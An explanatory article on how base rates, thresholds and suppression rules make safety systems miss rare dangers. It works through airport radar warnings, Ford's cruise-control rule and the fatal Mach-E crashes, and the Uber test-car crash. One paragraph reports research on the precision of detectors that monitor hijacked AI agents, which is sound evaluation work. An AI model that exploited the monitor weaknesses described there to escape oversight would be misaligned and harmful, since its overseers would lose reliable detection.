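# Filters and learned base rates that make safety systems miss rare deadly cases

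## Base rates, thresholds and how a filter becomes a blind spot

Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a stopped vehicle that the car's sensors have detected but never registered as moving. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported this in 2026.

Many safety systems watch a stream of inputs, nearly all harmless, and have to pick out the few that are dangerous. The inputs may be radar echoes from a road, X-ray images of luggage, blood samples or messages to a chatbot. Each false alarm causes some trouble, so designers make the system treat ordinary-looking inputs as safe, by writing a rule or by training a statistical model on data with few dangerous examples. This usually works without anyone noticing. It fails when a dangerous input looks ordinary or arrives in a situation where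 the designers have turned off the system's response.

The theory of such decisions is older than machine learning. Engineers worked out much of it in the 1950s to detect electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it.

### The terms

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all inputs that are truly dangerous. A *prior* is the probability a system assigns to danger before it weighs the evidence in a given input, and it may be far from the base rate. Designers often build in a prior without writing down any probability, through a delay before an alarm sounds, a valid range for a sensor reading, a list of the classes a recogniser may choose from, a threshold or the mix of examples in the training data. Any of these is an *engineered prior*. A *suppression rule* is a hand-written rule that stops a system from reacting to a kind of input, whatever the other evidence.

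A *false alarm* is an alarm set off by a harmless input, and a *miss* is a dangerous input that sets off no alarm. *Recall* is the share of dangerous inputs that the system catches. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are set off by dangerous inputs. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that set off an alarm. A system can have both a tiny false-alarm rate and very low precision.

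The *threshold* is the score or confidence above which the system acts. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with an invented test for glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In their example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 can come from either, so any cut-off produces errors, and moving it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both takes better evidence. The paper also gives figures for mammograms. A radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer might catch 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of 100 healthy women, while one who acts at 2% might catch 95 and wrongly flag 50.

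### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a system handles 10 million inputs and 100 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Its detector is very good, with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. It catches 99 of the 100 dangerous inputs, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which produces about 10,000 false alarms. Precision is 99 / (99 + 10,000), or just under 1%, so about one alarm in a hundred is real.

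A system that never alarms would be wrong 100 times in 10 million, giving it an accuracy (the share of all inputs it sorts correctly) of 99.999%. The good detector makes about 10,000 errors, so its accuracy is 99.9%. An engineer who tunes for accuracy will therefore drift towards the useless system, and a model that learns from such data can learn the same lopsided frequencies without any engineer intending it.

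*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general relation:

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

If recall and the false-alarm rate stay fixed, precision falls towards zero as danger gets rarer. To reach 50% precision, the detector in the example above would have to cut its false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000, without losing recall. This is why Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, similarly argued that because collisions are rare, even a sensitive warning system with few false alarms per hour of driving will mostly warn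 of collisions that were not going to happen.

Published test results can easily hide the effect of the base rate. A popular summary figure, the AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen dangerous input a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect detector scores 1, and the base rate does not affect the result. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control, one of which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of the runs and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, that detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, about one alert in 250 was a real attack, a precision of 0.4%. The choice of harmless examples mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, because harmless runs that resembled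 attacks set off more alerts than plainly innocent ones. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the harmless inputs used to measure it. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) observes that the major validation studies of tools that flag defendants as a risk before trial typically report the equivalent of AUROC and rarely report the precision at the threshold in use.

### When an alarm is worth raising

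A system can have low precision without alarming too often. If a miss is bad enough, one real catch may justify a hundred false alarms, and simple algebra gives the acceptable ratio.

Write q for the probability that the input at hand is dangerous, given all the evidence in it. Let a false alarm cost F and a miss cost M. Reacting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, because the reaction is wasted only if the input is harmless. Staying silent has an expected cost of q × M. Reacting is the cheaper course when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, or, rearranged, when

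q / (1 − q) > F / M

The left-hand side is the odds of danger. Bayes' theorem splits those odds into a product. One factor is the odds before anybody looked at the input, p / (1 − p). The other is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable this evidence is from a dangerous input than from a harmless one. Substituting gives the rule for acting:

alarm when likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − p) / p

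Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the rule in 1954, in a fuller version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. Swets and colleagues give that version and describe it as "little known or used". At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the required evidence changes with how much harm each kind of error does, as follows:

| Cost of a miss, counted in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed before alarming |
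|---|---|
| 1 | about 100,000 |
| 1,000 | about 100 |
| 100,000 | about 1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.1 |

An alarm from the detector in the example carries a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, ignoring all its alarms would be correct. Acting on them becomes correct once a miss is about 101 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a low bar for a machine that guards lives. In the last row, the threshold is a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so the rule recommends an alarm even when the evidence favours harmlessness by nearly ten to one. An input with no evidence either way would also trigger an alarm.

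Nobody could use a car that behaved like this, which suggests the formula is missing something. It gives every false alarm the same weight, although the ten-thousandth does more damage than the first. It also counts the harm as averted whenever an alarm sounds, even if a tired operator ignores it.

### The case for suppressing false alarms

Some false alarms do harm directly. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported on two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public cannot tell whether a false detection was involved, but stopping on a fast road is clearly dangerous. In medicine, the harm falls on the patient. Swets and colleagues describe a company screening its employees for HIV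 at a base rate of about 3 in 1,000. They calculate that even after a positive result on both the screening test and the more conclusive confirmatory test, the probability of infection is only 13%, so six of every seven people with that result would be wrongly told they had the virus.

People tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, to alarms that are usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. According to Swets and colleagues, false alarms in airliner cockpits became so common that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, at one point ordered collision-warning devices on commercial airliners shut down because they distracted pilots and controllers so badly. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 result by Sorkin and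 Woods that a person with an automated alarm may do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. If so, a stricter threshold can raise the number of dangers people deal with, even though the machine detects fewer.

Drivers can also turn a warning system off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, checked Honda cars brought in for service and found lane departure warning switched on in only a third of them. Forward collision warning was on in all but one, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, so drivers were not rejecting all warnings. They found the lane alerts annoying. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* lists similar complaints, including false alarms, constant beeping and steering that seems to over-correct. A disabled warning has a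 recall of zero, so designers have good reason to fear false alarms.

Warnings can also be made less annoying without silencing them. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that the share of cars with lane systems switched on had reached 87% by 2024, up from 51% in a similar study eight years before. Several manufacturers had replaced beeps with a vibrating seat or steering wheel. Some had also moved the off switch from a button into a settings menu, so part of the increase may have come from drivers not bothering to turn the systems off rather than from approval. Another option, which Swets and colleagues mention in passing, is a graded response with several thresholds, each tied to an action of different severity. Easing off the accelerator unnecessarily does far less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop, so by the rule above it needs less evidence.

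### Wrong costs and wrong base rates

Suppressing alarms is therefore legitimate, and a strict threshold may be right. But some thresholds are wrong because nobody considered how much harm a miss would do. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard learning algorithms aim to maximize accuracy, so they implicitly act only when the probability of danger exceeds 0.5. That threshold is correct if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. Otherwise, the system should act when the probability exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. If a miss is a million times worse, the threshold is about one in a million. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

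Often nobody has chosen the threshold. In the 1970s the US Air Force carried 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, including 121 who used ultrasound. Swets and colleagues plotted the results and found that some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others reported cracks in nearly every uncracked specimen. A missed crack in a wing can kill a planeload of passengers and a false alarm only grounds an aircraft, which is a reason to report cracks on weak evidence. But cracks are so rare, Swets and colleagues note, that even moderate to strict thresholds tend to produce an unworkable number of false alarms. The threshold should reflect both how rare cracks are and how much harm each kind of error does, and the Air Force bases apparently considered neither.

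Another fault is to use an average base rate where danger is far more likely than average. The HIV tests of the 1980s are the clearest example. Their manufacturers set the thresholds for screening donated blood, and the thresholds didn't change when the tests were used on other groups. About 30 in 100,000 low-risk blood donors carried the virus, compared with 45,000 in 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics, which treat heroin addiction. Swets and colleagues calculate that, if the consequences of errors stay constant, the likelihood ratio that justifies a positive result falls from about 3,000 in the first group to nearly 1 in the second, so no single threshold can suit both. The consequences also changed when the tests were used on patients, because a false alarm about a donation wastes a pint of blood, while one about a person means further tests and at least a week of distress.

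Elkan gives a correction for a changed base rate, which amounts to dividing the odds the system reports by the old prior odds and multiplying by the new. Suppose a classifier tuned to a base rate of 1 in 100,000 puts the probability of danger at 1%. In a setting where 1 input in 100 is dangerous, the same evidence gives a probability of about 91%. The calculation assumes that dangerous inputs look the same in both settings, and that harmless inputs do too. That is a strong assumption, but making no correction means assuming something stronger, that the setting carries no information.

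### Hard rules and soft priors

With either of these faults, enough evidence can still change the system's conclusion. Suppose the prior odds of danger are 1 to 10 million, and two independent sensors each return evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of danger. But a suppression rule acts like a prior of zero within its scope, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. For this reason, statisticians warn against assigning a prior of exactly zero to anything logically possible.

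The FAA's radar facility on the Pacific island of Guam had a program that warned controllers when an aircraft flew too low. It originally covered everything within 54 nautical miles of the radar antenna. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* recounts that staff, because of the volume of nuisance alerts, restricted the warnings to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on its night approach through rain and struck a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Radar was tracking the aircraft, but no altitude or rate of descent inside the 54-mile circle could trigger a warning.

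Had the program worked as first intended, an alert would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact, which the NTSB judged long enough for the controllers to pass it on and the crew to climb away. The findings, reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), list the main causes as the captain's poorly briefed and poorly flown approach and the other crew members' failure to challenge it, with the inhibition as a contributing factor. There is also some doubt about whether 64 seconds would have been enough, because the captain did not react properly when the aircraft's own ground proximity system called out in the cockpit.

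Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed on the rule as a stopgap until someone found a better way to reduce nuisance alerts, but NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) notes that no document records the agreement. The change took effect in February 1995. An evaluation that July mentioned that the warning was inhibited, and the next version of the software, in April 1996, kept the setting. Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA had the warning back in full operation with adjusted parameters. A less restrictive filter had therefore been possible, though it produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

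### Blind spots, random misses and absent signals

Guam's inhibited circle was a *blind spot*, a describable set of dangerous inputs that a system systematically misses. Anyone who knew the setting could have drawn the circle on a map. The one danger in a hundred that the detector misses in the worked example may instead be a chance miss. Perhaps the reading fell just under the threshold, as a diseased eye sometimes gives a low pressure, and the detector would have caught it on another day. A second look helps a great deal with chance misses. If two independent looks each miss 1% of dangers, both will miss only one in 10,000. But repeated looks through the same filter will not find a danger in its blind spot.

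When overall recall is 99%, the missed 1% of dangerous cases may be scattered at random, or it may be every instance of one uncommon kind of danger. To tell which, testers have to measure recall separately on each *slice*, a subset of inputs that share a feature. With dangers this rare, an ordinary test sample may contain no example from the slice that matters.

Sometimes a system fails because nothing reached its sensors, as when a camera faces a black road or a hill blocks a radar. Loosening a rule or lowering a threshold won't help then. The system needs another sensor or a slower approach. Often, however, a sensor does deliver a faint signal, which the system discounts because of a strong prior. Where a rule has discarded a good signal, the repair may need no new hardware, and one deliberate trial can expose the fault. Before the Guam crash, the FAA did not require a check of the low-altitude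 warning when a new radar was commissioned. Afterwards it sent its own aircraft to test the warning at 23 sites, and at Florence, South Carolina, the flights revealed another, previously unnoticed area where the warning was inhibited.

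## Ford's cruise control and stopped vehicles at highway speed

Ford's rule for the Mach-E applies to stopped vehicles that the car's sensors have already detected. It works much like the software rule at Guam, which suppressed the warning while the radar was tracking flight 801. Ford's rule exists because of limits on what a car's radar can measure.

### Radar echoes from stopped cars and bridges

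A car radar sends out radio waves and uses each echo to measure an object's distance, the speed at which the gap is closing and, much less precisely, the object's direction. Radar is good at following traffic because it measures closing speed. When a car doing 75 mph comes up behind a truck doing 60, the gap closes at 15 mph, which distinguishes the truck from fixed objects beside the road.

When a car approaches a stopped truck at 75 mph, its radar measures the same closing speed for the truck as for road signs, crash barriers and the next bridge. The radar can then distinguish the truck from them only by direction.

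Cruise control has to make that distinction from far away because it brakes gently. At a steady 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity), a car takes about 190 metres to stop from 75 mph. At that distance, a 12-foot traffic lane is only about 1.1 degrees wide, and the underside of a bridge with 16 feet of clearance is about 1.3 degrees above a radar in the bumper. Many radars of the Mach-E's generation could not distinguish directions that close together, especially vertically. These angles assume a straight, level road. On a bend, or just before a rise, a sign or a bridge may be directly in front of the car.

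The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists false detections of fixed objects, such as overpasses and bridge abutments, among radar's main limitations. According to the report, manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold emergency braking when only radar detects a stationary vehicle.

A camera can help, because software can recognise the outline of a car in an image. But camera images are poorer at night, and a camera measures distance less accurately than radar. Carmakers therefore combine the two, a technique called *sensor fusion*. The Mach-E had a camera at the top of the windscreen, a mid-range radar behind the middle of the front bumper and four short-range radars at the corners.

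### The rule and its cut-off speed

BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout. The cruise control holds a set speed and a gap to the vehicle in front, so its rule on stopped vehicles applies whenever BlueCruise is on.

Ford told the NTSB that it chose the rule because of false alarms. The sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and sudden braking for no reason affects the traffic around the car. Ford's representatives added that the risk of picking the wrong target grows with distance, and said they believed the company's approach was consistent with the industry's.

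The base rate supports ignoring stationary objects at highway speed, because a car on a fast-moving highway passes far more fixed objects than vehicles stopped in its lane. It is also sensible to exempt anything the sensors have detected moving, since it can't be a bridge. A car that brakes to a halt within sensor range is therefore not ignored. The rule does exclude vehicles that had already stopped when the sensors first detected them, including broken-down cars, crashed cars and those at the back of a standing queue.

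However, this rule suppresses braking no matter how strong the evidence is. At 64 mph the cruise control may brake for a stopped car if the sensors detect it with enough confidence, but at 66 mph it will not brake at any confidence level. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so the rule applies at speeds where failing to brake does the most harm.

Two federal agencies give different speeds at which Ford's cruise control starts ignoring stationary objects. The NTSB puts the cut-off at 65 mph, while *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts it at 62 mph. Neither agency explains the difference. The lower figure is about 100 km/h, so it may reflect a metric setting in the software, but that is a guess. Both of the Mach-Es in the fatal crashes described below were going faster than 65 mph.

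According to the NTSB, the owner's manual did not mention that above a certain speed the car would not slow for a stopped vehicle, though it did warn that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system. Ford also let drivers use BlueCruise well above that speed, up to 80 mph in the hands-free mode and up to 113 mph in the mode that requires hands on the wheel.

### The separate threshold for emergency braking

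The Mach-E had two other systems to help avoid hitting a stopped vehicle. Forward collision warning alerts the driver with a chime and a message, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes hard if the driver does not respond. The cruise control's cut-off does not apply to either system. According to the manual, both worked at speeds from 3 mph to the car's top speed, for moving and stationary vehicles.

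For emergency braking, the fusion software rates its confidence in each detection from 0 to 5, and the system brakes only at 5. The warning requires less certainty, since a needless chime does less harm than a needless emergency stop. Unlike the cruise-control rule, this design lets strong evidence trigger braking at any speed. But Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of radar and camera systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes, which included high speed and darkness.

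On a highway at night, the cruise control therefore would not respond to a stopped car and the emergency brake probably would not either, so drivers had to rely on themselves to notice the car and brake.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. The Mach-E hit it from behind without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died. Investigators never established why the Honda had stopped, but its driver had roughly four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a person drunk, which may have contributed.

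Visibility was good for a night-time crash. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in plain view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Mach-E's speed. Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A Chevrolet ahead of the Mach-E had moved quickly into the right lane to avoid the Honda, 5 to 15 seconds before the crash by its driver's estimate. The NTSB concluded that the Chevrolet did not keep the Honda hidden until the last moment.

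The driver of the Mach-E was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

A camera on the steering column was supposed to catch this kind of inattention. The system had alerted him twice in the last 30 seconds, but during the final five it classified him as attentive. Ford defined distraction as looking away for five unbroken seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. This design biased the system towards classifying drivers as attentive. To earn top ratings from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, a car must also detect repeated short glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB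 estimates that this driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds.

The module that should have recorded what the radar and camera detected saved no data, perhaps because the crash cut its power. So nobody can tell whether the sensors missed the Honda, or detected it and the cruise-control rule discarded it.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Moments earlier, a Hyundai Genesis had swerved around the two cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Mach-E hit the Elantra without braking and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was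 getting out.

This time the module recorded the last two seconds, at 0.2-second intervals. The first two entries show a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and well to the right, almost certainly the Genesis. The next six show no vehicle. At 0.4 seconds before impact, the fusion system reported a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with a confidence of 0. The camera had not identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection probably came from radar alone. Emergency braking did not engage. The system requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if the warning sounded.

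Detection came too late for the confidence threshold to have caused the two deaths. Under the NTSB's braking assumptions, a deceleration of 1 g after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force, braking at the moment of detection would have taken only about 5 mph off a 72 mph impact. A more lenient threshold would not have helped either, because the confidence never rose above zero.

The failure came earlier, two seconds before impact, when the Mach-E was about 209 feet from the Elantra and, on the same assumptions, needed about 190 feet to stop. By then the Genesis had reached the next lane and was probably no longer in the way. If the system had confidently detected the Elantra at that point, it could have just barely prevented the crash, but it did not report the car for another 1.6 seconds.

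The cruise-control rule cannot have mattered much in Philadelphia either, because the system reported no stationary vehicle for it to ignore until the crash was unavoidable. In San Antonio, the Honda was in view for so long that the rule may have been decisive, but the evidence is missing.

### The drivers' part

The NTSB attributes both crashes mainly to the drivers. In San Antonio, the probable cause was that the driver failed to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from relying too heavily on the automation. The Board also lists as contributing factors the inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane.

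The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08. She was probably looking at a phone held up at the top of the steering wheel, which the monitoring camera could not distinguish from looking at the road. The Board listed her speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise properly to its speed-limiting system as contributing factors, but not the late detection of the Elantra.

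These findings are fair but incomplete. In both cases the NTSB judged that the driver had an adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin an evasive manoeuvre. But even attentive people find rare hazards hard to notice. The NTSB cites a 2022 experiment in which Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe showed people very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. Few drivers expect a parked car in the fast lane at three in the morning, so the driver who is meant to cover for the software is likely to discount the same event because it is rare, as the software does.

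### Why the tests missed it

The Mach-E did well in the standard crash-avoidance tests. The table compares the highest speeds at which testers drove it toward a stopped vehicle, when the model was new, with the speeds that mattered in 2024.

| Test or event | System involved | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| US New Car Assessment Program | Emergency braking | up to 25 mph |
| IIHS | Emergency braking | up to 25 mph |
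| US New Car Assessment Program | Collision warning | up to 45 mph |
| Euro NCAP | Emergency braking and collision warning | up to about 50 mph |
| Ford's rule takes effect | Cruise control | 62 or 65 mph |
| Philadelphia crash | All three | 72.4 mph |
| San Antonio crash | All three | 74.7 mph |

None of the tests came within 10 mph of the cut-off. They also covered warnings and emergency braking, whereas the rule is in the cruise control. According to the NTSB, neither the federal programme, nor the IIHS, nor the magazine *Consumer Reports* evaluates adaptive cruise control. The IIHS and *Consumer Reports* did rate BlueCruise, and it scored well compared with other manufacturers' systems.

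A simple test, driving toward a dummy car at 70 mph with the cruise control on, would have exposed the rule. Euro NCAP began to rate cruise control in 2024, including its response to stationary vehicles, and the October 2025 version of its protocol covers speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph). The IIHS raised the top speed in its emergency-braking test in 2025, but only to 43 mph.

Ford knew about the rule because it had written it, but it lacked good information on how often the rule did harm. Drivers notice and complain when a car brakes for a bridge, but when it fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, they usually brake themselves, and if there is a crash, the manufacturer may not hear of it. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterward, from the driver's post on a forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB contacted the company.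 The NTSB warns that the federal data on such crashes are probably incomplete. A manufacturer that tunes its system using reports from the road will therefore tend to hear far more about false alarms than about misses.

### How harmful is phantom braking?

Drivers call it *phantom braking* when a car slows sharply for no visible reason. Ford's case for the rule depends on how dangerous phantom braking is, and the best recent evidence concerns Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA ended a four-year inquiry into unexpected deceleration because it had found little evidence of a hazard.

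This weakens Ford's argument, but less than it might seem. The Teslas had their own filters against false detections, so the inquiry measured only the harm from the phantom braking those filters failed to prevent. It does not show how often or how hard an unfiltered system would brake.

The known harm from the rule is also small in absolute terms. Ford told NHTSA that about 2.5 million of its vehicles had some form of partial automation. NHTSA reviewed crash reports from those vehicles and found the two fatal crashes and four other frontal collisions with stopped or slow-moving vehicles or other stationary objects. That is a low rate, even allowing for poor reporting. Ford has not published an estimate of how often the cruise control would brake falsely without the rule, so it is unknown whether this rate is lower than the rate of crashes the rule prevents.

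Ford also had alternatives to ignoring stopped vehicles or braking hard for every bridge. The cruise control could have eased off the accelerator or alerted the driver on weak evidence of a stopped vehicle, then braked as the evidence grew. Ford could also have capped BlueCruise at the highest speed at which the cruise control still responds to stopped vehicles.

A speed cap would have annoyed customers, but there is little sign that it would have caused more deaths. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars, in which partial automation did not lower crash rates beyond what warnings and emergency braking already achieved. The Board recommended that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines for manufacturers to set maximum speeds based on what their systems can do. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and to tighten the system's speed tolerances,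 but it did not ask Ford to remove the rule on stationary vehicles.

### The federal investigations

NHTSA opened its inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, EA25001, which covers about 129,000 Mach-Es. The NHTSA document that opened this analysis has the best evidence that the cruise-control rule affects ordinary driving. Investigators had gathered 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash, from the Mach-E and other Ford models, and found a trend of owners complaining that the cruise control had failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow-moving vehicle ahead. Many had not expected this, and had to brake hard themselves or were saved by the emergency braking. Some of these incidents probably had other causes, because the rule does not cover slow-moving vehicles.

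In June 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) told Ford to produce its internal documents on any design choice that restricts braking according to the car's speed or the type of hazard. It also asked for the engineering justification for each speed threshold and the alternatives Ford considered. Ford's answers could show whether anyone weighed missed hazards against false alarms. When the NTSB published its findings in March 2026, CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight* still described federal investigations as ongoing, and no recall or closure of EA25001 appears to have followed.

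Regulators had already seen this problem with Tesla. In January 2018 a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit a fire engine parked across a lane in Culver City, California, after the vehicle in front had moved out of the way. By August 2021 NHTSA had counted 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes, and it opened an investigation. The investigation led to a recall in December 2023 of about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on US roads. The remedy was a software update that added warnings to keep drivers attentive, so it addressed driver inattention more than the system's failure to detect stopped vehicles. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the update had worked.

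The problem persists, and it also affects software from companies that don't make cars. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to cars from many manufacturers. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes were into stopped vehicles, and that 11 people were injured in addition to the three killed. The investigation will have to establish whether openpilot has anything like Ford's rule or simply failed to detect the vehicles.

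### What the new braking standard requires

Until recently, no US rule required cars to brake automatically for a stopped vehicle at any speed. Congress ordered one in 2021, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) created FMVSS 127, a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to the NTSB's summary, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. From there to about 90 mph, the brakes must engage, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car. The same requirements apply in the dark with dipped headlights.

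The standard also guards against phantom braking. In two tests at 50 mph, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks and passes between two parked cars. The system fails if it brakes by more than 0.25 g. These checks are sensible, but neither reproduces an approach to a sign or overpass at highway speed, which Ford gave as its reason for the rule.

The NTSB estimated how the standard might have changed the San Antonio crash. To stop from 62 mph, a car must start braking at least 146 feet before the obstacle. A car that started braking at the same point at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, the probability of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph, so the San Antonio driver might well have lived. But the calculation assumes that a system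 that passes at 62 mph would detect the obstacle from the same distance at 74 mph. The standard does not require this, and a system that braked only a car's length before impact at 74 mph would seem to comply.

In Philadelphia, at the posted limit of 45 mph, the standard would have required the car to stop without touching the Elantra.

FMVSS 127 also has a gap because it covers emergency braking but not cruise control, so a manufacturer could comply fully and keep a rule like Ford's. The cruise control would then hold its speed towards a stopped car until the emergency brake intervened. That would be much safer than what the Mach-E offered in 2024, but the car would still not brake automatically until the last moment.

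Most new vehicles must comply by September 2029, but that date could change. Carmakers have challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the US law firm Nelson Mullins, the Department of Transportation told the court on 23 March 2026 that it was preparing a proposal to amend parts of the standard and give manufacturers two more years to meet its hardest requirements. The court has put the case on hold in the meantime. The 2029 deadline stands unless the department adopts the change.

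## Hazards that Uber's and Waymo's self-driving cars detected but discounted

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the Mach-E in San Antonio, this car kept a detailed log of what its sensors detected. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car braked for her only in the last 0.2 seconds, if at all.

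The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. It had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The car drove itself on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. An employee in the driver's seat, known as a vehicle operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

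The table follows the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or, if it could not identify the object, "other".

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
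| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency |
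| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because its planned route called for a right turn, not because of the woman.

The software planned to steer around her to the right 1.5 seconds before impact. She was walking from the car's left to its right, so the plan could work only if she stood still. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path and it no longer had room to steer past her.

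### Three assumptions about how objects move

The software predicted an object's path by combining its label with its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The label usually supplied a goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane.

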